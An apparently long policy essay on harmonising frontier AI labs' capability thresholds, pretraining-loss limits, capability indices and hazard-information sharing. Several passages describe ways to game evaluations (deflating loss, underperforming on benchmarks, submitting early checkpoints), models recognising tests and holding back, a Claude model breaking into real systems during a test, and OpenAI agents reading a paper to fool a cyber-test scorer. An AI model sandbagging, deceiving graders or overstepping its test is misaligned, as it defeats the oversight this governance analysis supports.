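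Two models released in April 2026 illustrate the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so its more capable model triggered no requirements under its policy. Anterola and colleagues leave out that Anthropic nevertheless kept Mythos Preview from the general public and offered it to organisations that secure critical software. In practice, Anthropic was at least as cautious as OpenAI, but outsiders could not have known beforehand that it would be, or held it to account if it had not been.

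A company can find its own threshold too loosely worded. In April Anthropic admitted that its threshold for novel biological weapons, read literally, covered "many models already" and didn't describe the risk the company had in mind. It rewrote the threshold in May.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research caused more confusion in November. The threshold is met if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling of progress and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." A day later, it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second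 is about the company's research as a whole.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A doubling would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speed-up over 2024, and only Google can decide whether it is "substantial" under Google's threshold.

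### A common floor and a shared test

Anterola and colleagues use "harmonisation" to mean a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring it. A company may set itself a stricter threshold but not a weaker one, and an auditor who follows the procedure should reach the same verdict as the company. The paper develops the threshold and procedure separately for cyberattack, biological weapons and AI research.

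For cyberattack, the lowest floor is one complete takeover of the 32-step network. Every company would have to use the same supporting software, the same budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and a number of attempts fixed in advance. The token budget matters because performance rose by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. No model managed a full takeover before 2026, so this floor marks a real change in ability. A complete takeover is also harder to dispute than a pass mark of, say, 5%.

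Anterola and colleagues want the statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the matter. But one lucky run is still enough, because the bound they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of meeting this criterion in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. If companies were free to choose the number of attempts, they could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

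The leading models have already passed this floor. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose higher floors for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems, but they have not yet set pass marks for them.

To explain why the cyber floor matters, they estimate the damage a model could do:

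expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attacks attempted, P the chance that one succeeds, and h the average loss when it does. They assume that, without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year to take over large companies' systems, that half succeed, and that each success costs $4 million, which makes $100 billion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview would add a tenth as many attempts, of which 60% would succeed:

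5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The estimated extra harm from ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. The paper doubles this estimate for open weights and cuts it to $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access. To get below $1 billion, a figure the paper takes from California's law, a company would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure from public access.

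Most of these inputs are guesses. An outside estimate supports the starting total of $500 billion in cybercrime a year, but its range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues themselves chose how to divide the total among types of attack and which multipliers to use for open and vetted access. They use 60% as the chance of a company takeover, though they get 8.4% when they multiply the chances of its separate steps. They also leave out what defenders gain from AI.

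The calculation also has a problem that better data would not fix. On the same assumptions, a model that never completes the takeover still causes $49.9 billion of harm, nearly all of it through phishing and other low-skill crime. The $1 billion line therefore doesn't justify putting the floor between zero takeovers and one. Anterola and colleagues say the floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The calculation is probably most useful as a list of what auditors should measure.

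They don't base the threshold for automated AI research on estimated harm, because it has no precedent. Their floor is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months, measured by an index that combines many benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of the floor. The baseline has to be a fixed period in the past, because if it moved with recent progress, a company could speed up steadily for years without ever reaching five times the baseline rate.

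The figure of five comes from OpenAI. Anterola and colleagues show that it is compatible with Anthropic's doubling, if Anthropic's lasts a year and OpenAI's "several months" means three. Each then yields one extra year of normal progress:

(2 − 1) × 1 year = (5 − 1) × ¼ year = 1 year

But their floor measures speed, not how much extra progress has built up. A company that worked at double speed for three years would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the floor.

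### One model under three frameworks

One way to judge how much a floor would change in practice is to apply it to a model with the biological test results that Claude Opus 4.5 had in November 2025. Opus 4.5 scored about 38% on a test of practical virology problems, on which experts average about 22%. It had reached the ceiling on written questions about planning an attack. In a trial of how much the model helped people, those who used it scored 1.97 times as high on their written protocols as those who did not, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance.

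Anthropic would apply the safeguards for its lower threshold, as it has done as a precaution since May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 in such a trial. These safeguards include filters on dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the weights. The results don't show whether the model meets the higher threshold, which requires that it could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

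OpenAI would probably rate the model High, which would require it to put safeguards in place before release. In 2025 it treated GPT-5, which had a similar virology score of about 41%, as High even though it had no definitive evidence that novices could use GPT-5 to make a weapon.

Google might decide otherwise, because its critical level requires added harm on a severe scale. It judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that level. If the model in the example helped mostly with planning, Google could place it at a lower "tracked" level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google would still assess the remaining risk before release, but it would not need a safety case. It recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals only at the critical level. Even at that level, it may take into account that rivals offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

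A common floor would replace these three judgements with one. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages and multiply the chances of getting through each. Suppose there are only four: planning, obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and releasing it. Suppose also that a novice without AI has these chances (the numbers are invented):

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.004, or 0.4%

A model that makes planning certain raises the total probability only from 0.4% to 0.5%, because planning was not the main obstacle. A model that doubles the chance of preparing the weapon doubles the total to 0.8%. Today's tests are best at measuring knowledge and planning, and worst at measuring the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill. Those stages may also be weaker barriers than they look. If there are two independent ways to obtain materials, each with a 0.2 chance of working, the chance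 that at least one works is 0.36. Laboratory robots and biological design tools could lower the barriers further.

For the floor, experts would estimate how much the model helps at each stage and how unsure they are, and a computer would run the calculation many times with values drawn from their estimates. The model would cross the floor if, for example, it at least doubled the chance of success in more than a tenth of the runs, mainly by helping at the stages that hold attackers back. In the example, with planning already certain and nothing else changed, the chance of preparing the weapon would have to be 0.16 or higher in more than a tenth of the runs. All three companies would then have to add safeguards, and Google could not keep the model at its tracked level. The companies would still have to agree on what the safeguards should be.

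Nobody can currently apply this floor, because the expert estimates don't exist. There is also almost no record to check such estimates against, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare. Anterola and colleagues therefore call the floor a specification of what to measure next. The shared test for biological weapons is further from ready than the test for any other hazard, even though the three companies' similar wording makes these weapons look like the easiest hazard to agree on.

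### Risk, capability and margins for error

The companies could instead agree on a limit for the risk itself, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Such a limit is closer to what the public cares about, and it takes good safeguards and careful release into account. But two honest companies could differ a hundredfold in their estimates, and neither could prove the other wrong. Capability thresholds are easier to test but are a weak guide to harm, which depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues follow an earlier proposal by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung to use risk estimates to set the capability threshold, then test whether a model has reached it. This seems right for an agreement between rivals, because each must be able to check the other.

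Any capability threshold needs a margin, since tests tend to understate what a model can do. Users may find better ways of prompting it than the testers did, or spend more computing power. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Its policy had also called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted that it could not reliably predict how much a model would gain from that increase. Models have since become better at detecting when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may hold back.

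Developers can build in a safety margin by setting the trigger low and accepting false alarms, as Google does with its alert thresholds. They can also act when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did in August, which is a much stricter standard than waiting until tests confirm one. An agreement should specify which standard applies, because otherwise one company could act while another with the same threshold and the same uncertain result did not.

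### Would the floor become a ceiling?

Once an official minimum exists, a company that does more may find it hard to justify the cost to its investors, and if it cuts back, it can point to the minimum when critics complain. This objection is strongest for AI research. Anthropic decided in November that it had met its own threshold of a doubling. The proposed fivefold floor would not have triggered any response, so if Anthropic had replaced its own rule with the common one, there would have been no early warning.

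Yet even without a common floor, the companies have reasons to weaken their rules. Google writes that its safeguards will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy included a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. A common floor would put careful companies at less of a disadvantage, at least up to the level of the floor.

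Within three years of agreeing to halve CFCs, governments agreed to phase them out completely, whereas NIH steadily relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. Both had arranged to revise their rules as the evidence changed. Developers could do the same by setting several floors at rising levels of capability, reviewing them on fixed dates, and announcing whenever a model crosses a company's own stricter threshold. A floor lets companies keep stricter thresholds, which is a reason to prefer it to complete uniformity. Uniformity would require Anthropic to abandon its stricter rule and would give every developer the blind spots of a single test.

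### What companies promised in Seoul and what the law requires

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later compared twelve published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not xAI's.

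Lawmakers then built on the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its Code of Practice offers a framework as a way to comply. All three laws require a developer to work out how its models could cause a catastrophe, decide what it will do about it, and put this in writing, but none sets a test score at which safeguards must begin.

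The laws have not unified the companies' own definitions either. OpenAI regards a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far above the legal threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the new legal requirements, acknowledges that the company's main framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses the legal definitions in separate documents.

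California can penalise a developer for departing from its own framework, but not for falling short of a standard that others meet. A company with strict thresholds therefore has more ways to break the law than one with weak thresholds. A legally binding minimum standard would reduce the advantage of having weak thresholds, but Anterola and colleagues note that no public body yet has the power to enforce one across companies.

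## Choosing a common measure of capability

Each threshold for pathogens, cyberattacks or AI research needs its own test, and some of those tests do not exist yet. Developers could instead agree on one number for a model's general capability, and promise not to pass a certain value until safety work has caught up. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss for this purpose and published OpenAI's figures, which AI companies rarely do. Anthropic published its figures twelve days later, but argued that a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models more capable and would be easy to evade.

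### What loss and perplexity measure

Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.69, and a loss of 0.76 gives about 2.14. One divided by the perplexity is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, which rises from 37% to 47% as the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76.

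Better prediction also means better compression, because a program can store a token using about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. At a loss of 0.99 the average token takes 1.43 bits, and at 0.76 it takes 1.10, so the compressed text is 23% smaller. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. If that is right, tracking how well models compress data is a good way to measure how fast AI is advancing.

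### OpenAI's curve

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives GPT-3.5 a perplexity of roughly 0.99 and puts OpenAI's latest models below 0.8. These figures can't be perplexities, because probabilities never exceed 1 and perplexity is therefore never below 1. The chart shows log-perplexity, which is the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it as an average of natural logarithms per token. A limit of "0.8" would be useless if its signatories could read it as either measure.

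The measured loss also depends on the test text. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Code is more predictable than most prose, so the losses are low. The sample is also small, as OpenAI admits.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out how flat the earlier line is. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly because of what the company did after pretraining.

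Some of the flatness may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the models' losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. That gap is about half the total fall on OpenAI's curve. Newer tokenizers usually produce fewer, longer tokens, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different concern, that recent models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code.

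New abilities appeared as the loss fell. Stanciuc lists fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open problems in mathematics. But nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when he saw the chart. A developer can forecast the loss of its next model fairly well and still not know whether that model could help a novice make a pathogen.

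Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He also wants common ways to test models, and wants developers to check each other's safety claims. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he also doesn't say who would judge whether a company has crossed it.

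According to Larsen and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Pachocki himself names four difficulties:

- companies' figures are hard to compare;
- a loss doesn't correspond to any test result that people can act on;
- it leaves out progress made after pretraining;
- nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible.

It is hard to tell how much a given improvement in loss matters without knowing the lowest loss possible. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that the earlier text doesn't determine. On OpenAI's sample, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove 40% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.70, but only 10% if it were 0.40.

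### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. His loss curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's capability index.

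Anthropic measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so a reader can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, and cannot tell from them which company is ahead. This is a problem for setting a common limit, but it may help in a race, because knowing that a rival is close can make both sides less careful.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table lists his figures, as reported in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, beside the scores in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own capability index. Brackets show Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

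| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 | 134 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 | 142 (138–143) |

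A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI also ranks o3 above GPT-4.5, and the ranges for their scores don't overlap, so this ranking doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. The Sonnets are weaker evidence because the difference between 3.5 and 3.6 is well within the margin of error. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound."

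GPT-4.5 is somewhat weaker evidence against Pachocki's position than it looks. OpenAI did not train it to reason step by step, as it did o1 and o3, so its score doesn't show how capable it could have become with more reinforcement learning. Someone trying to limit what a model could become might reasonably stop the one with the lower loss first, but a company will learn little from a finished model's loss about how dangerous it is.

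Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z zero probability, so its loss becomes infinite at the first Z in the test, yet it could be extremely capable. More subtly, a company could train its model to give a probability of one in a billion to a common symbol that makes up one token in 200. Each appearance of the symbol would add 20.7 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.10. At the pace of 2026, that would hide about eight months of progress. After the test, a little extra training would probably restore the symbol's normal probability.

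Kaplan's third objection, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), is that a limit would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models with unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki had warned in September that training a model hard on difficult goals can distort what it learned from good examples. The two chief scientists therefore seem to share this worry, which counts against using loss as the only limit.

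### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, put a number on Kaplan's first objection before Kaplan made it. On 30 November Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, asked how fast models get better when their loss stays the same. He used open-weight models because anyone can download them and measure their loss. His sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the base models' losses on recent code, web pages and other text, all of it newer than anything the models had trained on, and corrected for their different tokenizers. Then he fitted an equation of this form:

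Epoch AI score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The estimate of c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so the gain at a fixed loss was 52% of that improvement (interval 35% to 75%). If a limit had frozen loss and nothing else had changed, models would have gained about 14 points in two years instead of 27. A gain of 14 points is roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

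The type of text made little difference to the result, which is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's use of code. The equation also fits well, accounting for 90% of the variation in scores. But 19 models is a small sample, and Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. When he restricted the sample more drastically, for example to models from one company, the estimate changed more, though 52% always stayed within the margin of error.

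Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over to closed models. OpenAI's models provide a rough check. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, their loss barely moved while their score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152, about 9.5 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in each direction, so this doesn't contradict Ivanov's estimate, but it gives no reason to think closed models depend more on pretraining.

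Ivanov infers that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. "At most" is too strong, because his data come from years when developers kept producing better base models. If they stopped, reinforcement learning might run out of improvements, which would make the slowdown larger. But companies that couldn't improve pretraining would move people and computers to the later stages of training, which would make it smaller. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the limit would do little about the hazard that most worries its supporters.

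Larsen and colleagues also point out that a company under the limit could keep discovering better ways to pretrain without using them. If it later broke its promise, or the limit was loosened, it could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Thieves could also give the methods to a developer outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, since a delay gives people time even if some of the progress comes back later, but they would rather have developers limit research on pretraining methods as well.

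### Training compute

Governments have so far preferred to count the arithmetic operations that go into training. A common estimate for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A company knows this figure before training starts, and the chips and electricity are hard to hide. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

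That threshold now looks badly placed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on the day of Kaplan's post that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. A fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year as training methods improve, whereas a limit on loss accounts for those improvements. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing. Compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, as Kaplan stressed, so a company's total supply could be worth tracking even if the size of one training run is a poor guide to capability.

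Companies could get around a limit on compute by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by not counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data. A shared rule would have to define which of these operations count towards each model's total, and an outside party would need the data centres' logs to check that total.

### Capability indices

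An index such as Epoch AI's measures the finished model, so it includes reinforcement learning. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, by a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The model's expected score is

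1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With α = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should get 50%, and one whose ability is two units higher than the difficulty should get 88%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that not every model has to take every test. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if a third model shares a benchmark with each.

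Anthropic runs its own version. According to the companion notes, *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. For the seven models in the table, the two versions differ by little more than two points. The gap could be wider for newer models, where Anthropic's private tests count for more.

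Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Whoever maintains an index therefore has to keep adding harder tests, and each addition can shift the scale.

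Under a limit, a company that wanted to cheat on a benchmark would try to lower its score, rather than raise it as a cheating company does today, for example by training on the questions. It could let the model think for less time (Epoch AI labels many of its scores with the amount of reasoning the model was allowed) or train it to fail certain kinds of question. A shared index would therefore need fixed settings, secret questions and examiners who try hard to get the best out of each model. Another drawback is that a developer can measure a model's index score only once the model exists, whereas it can forecast loss before a training run and watch it during the run. By the time the score is known, someone may have stolen the model or put it to work on research.

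### How much of the research AI does

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, developers could measure that directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) covered the proposal on 17 September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic published a first set of figures and expects them to change if developers coordinate on pacing.

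These measures track the hazard most closely, but they are also the least like a standard test. The share of research done by AI could mean a share of the hours, the code or the decisions, and a company could lower its figure by having staff approve work they hardly read. A high share also doesn't necessarily mean fast progress, as Google's experience suggests. An evaluator would have to interview researchers, read internal records and estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

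METR has tried this at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report that METR's researchers believed much of the doubling in the company's pace was due to help from AI. But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. If METR made the same assessment at OpenAI, each company would have to trust METR's verdict on the other without seeing the reasons for it.

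### Running a shared test

Kaplan wants developers to track loss together with the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that monitoring and AI's part in the research deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover all of these, so the two companies are closer than the headlines about their exchange suggest. Combining measures would also make cheating harder, since a company that made its loss look bad would still have to explain a high index score.

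Loss is the easiest of these to standardise. Ivanov's procedure could serve as a first draft, with several kinds of recent text and a correction for tokenizers. The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the file. In the earlier example, a file of 4,000 characters would give both models a loss of 0.225 per character. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a common dataset fairly easily. The dataset would have to stay secret and be replaced regularly. Its text should also not come from any one company's AI, because a model may be better at predicting text in its own style. This is getting harder to ensure now that AI writes so much code.

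The examiner also has to test the right model. Loss falls steadily during pretraining, so a company could make its model look less capable by submitting a copy saved weeks before the end. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, so the examiner needs the base model, which companies seldom release. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to give a model they suspect some extra training to reveal any hidden abilities. They warn that even honest auditors may not agree on what counts as cheating, for example if a company starts training models to predict several tokens at once. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would have the access for this work, and they could tell the other companies only whether a model was above or below the limit.

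Developers could start without a common test. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that the change in each company's loss from one of its models to the next matters most at first, and companies can already report that. Each could promise not to train a model whose loss is more than a set amount below that of its latest model. But this would keep the companies in their current order, so a company in third place would have little reason to sign. A single limit for all would let the others catch up while the leader waited, which would give the leader less reason to sign. Several companies would then be waiting at the same limit.

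## Sharing knowledge of hazards between competitors

Developers could learn from a shared measure how capable each other's models are, but not what has gone wrong with them. In January 2026 a Claude model broke into real computer systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August, when it was searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed a worse incident of its own. Developers can learn a lot from each other's tests and accidents, but a company that shares what it knows may teach attackers, help its rivals or invite blame.

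### What developers would need to tell each other

The most important kinds of knowledge are results of tests for hazardous capabilities, incidents, failed safeguards, and evaluation methods. Any of them can be an information hazard, Nick Bostrom's term for the risk that true information causes harm when it spreads.

Suppose a developer finds that its model doubles a novice's chance of growing a particular pathogen. Other developers should hear this so that they can test for the same thing. But criminals could also learn from the result which model to use, and rivals could learn something about how far ahead the developer is. Details of an incident are usually less useful to attackers once someone has fixed the flaws, but a company that reports one exposes itself to lawsuits and bad press.

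Details of a failed safeguard help attackers as well as rival developers. A jailbreak, for example, is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training, and one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. The exact wording a rival needs to protect its own model is also what an attacker needs to get past that model's safeguards.

Sharing evaluation methods also carries risks. A good test for dangerous biology is partly a list of the steps that hold attackers back, and companies can use realistic tasks with automatic scoring to train their models as well as to test them. Models can also read what researchers publish. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents found the paper describing the cybersecurity test they were taking and used it to plan how to fool the scorer.

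Leaving out the details doesn't always remove the hazard. Bostrom distinguished data hazards, such as the genome of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, where just suggesting a possibility can be harmful, and attention hazards, where it can be harmful to show which of many possibilities is worth pursuing.

Companies that decide separately will also tend to publish too much. If five developers have the same dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bostrom and two co-authors called this the unilateralist's curse. Developers therefore have a good reason to agree on a rule beforehand, or at least to consult each other before publishing.

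### Who should hear what

| Audience | Suits | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Incidents that many people need to guard against | Attackers learn too |
| Rivals only | Jailbreaks, signs of an attack, test methods | Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone shares anything |
| Government only | Threats to national security | Other developers may not hear in time |
| A trusted third party | Private test results, disputed incidents | The company often controls what it sees |

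A company can share its knowledge of a hazard in stages. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first, and the public once a fix is available. This works less well for a model that can help someone make a pathogen. The developer can restrict the model, but people would still be vulnerable to the pathogen, so the details may never become safe to publish.

### The Frontier Model Forum

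The main channel between rivals is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes as follows:

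- vulnerabilities: flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data;
- threats: attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who may be behind them;
- capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum provides legal and technical arrangements that let members exchange this material confidentially without giving up intellectual property or breaching competition law. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared such material, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum had also used it to write guidance and assemble test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve either a harmless or a dangerous purpose.

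Outsiders can't judge how well this works. Felstead found very few public details of the mechanism in 2025, and the February update left out how many reports members had sent, how quickly they had sent them, and what had changed as a result. Anthropic says it began searching its own records in response to OpenAI's public disclosure in July, which suggests that no earlier private warning had prompted it to look.

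The agreement also doesn't reach everyone who would need a warning. Felstead's list does not include SpaceX or Nvidia, which both signed the White House accord, or any Chinese developer. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In a May brief, the Forum (2026) suggested that companies could also voluntarily tell governments about a new capability or early findings from their own tests.

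### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can also test each other's models for hazards. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published the results on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

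According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than the Claude models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse in simulated attempts at misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but gave more wrong answers.

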